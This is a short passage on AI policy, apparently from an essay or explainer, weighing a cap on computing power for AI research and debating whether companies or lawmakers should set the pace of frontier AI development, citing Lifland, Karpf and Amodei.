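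Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Such a cap is easier to define than a cap on intelligence. It would slow research a great deal if research needs ever more computing power, but much less if AI can make up for missing chips by choosing better experiments, and it is disputed which of these is true.

People also disagree about who should set the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay by asking whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In the second essay, Amodei asks for binding legislation, which answers part of this objection. Until such a law exists, however, each company decides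 how long to wait and can change its mind if a competitor doesn't wait.
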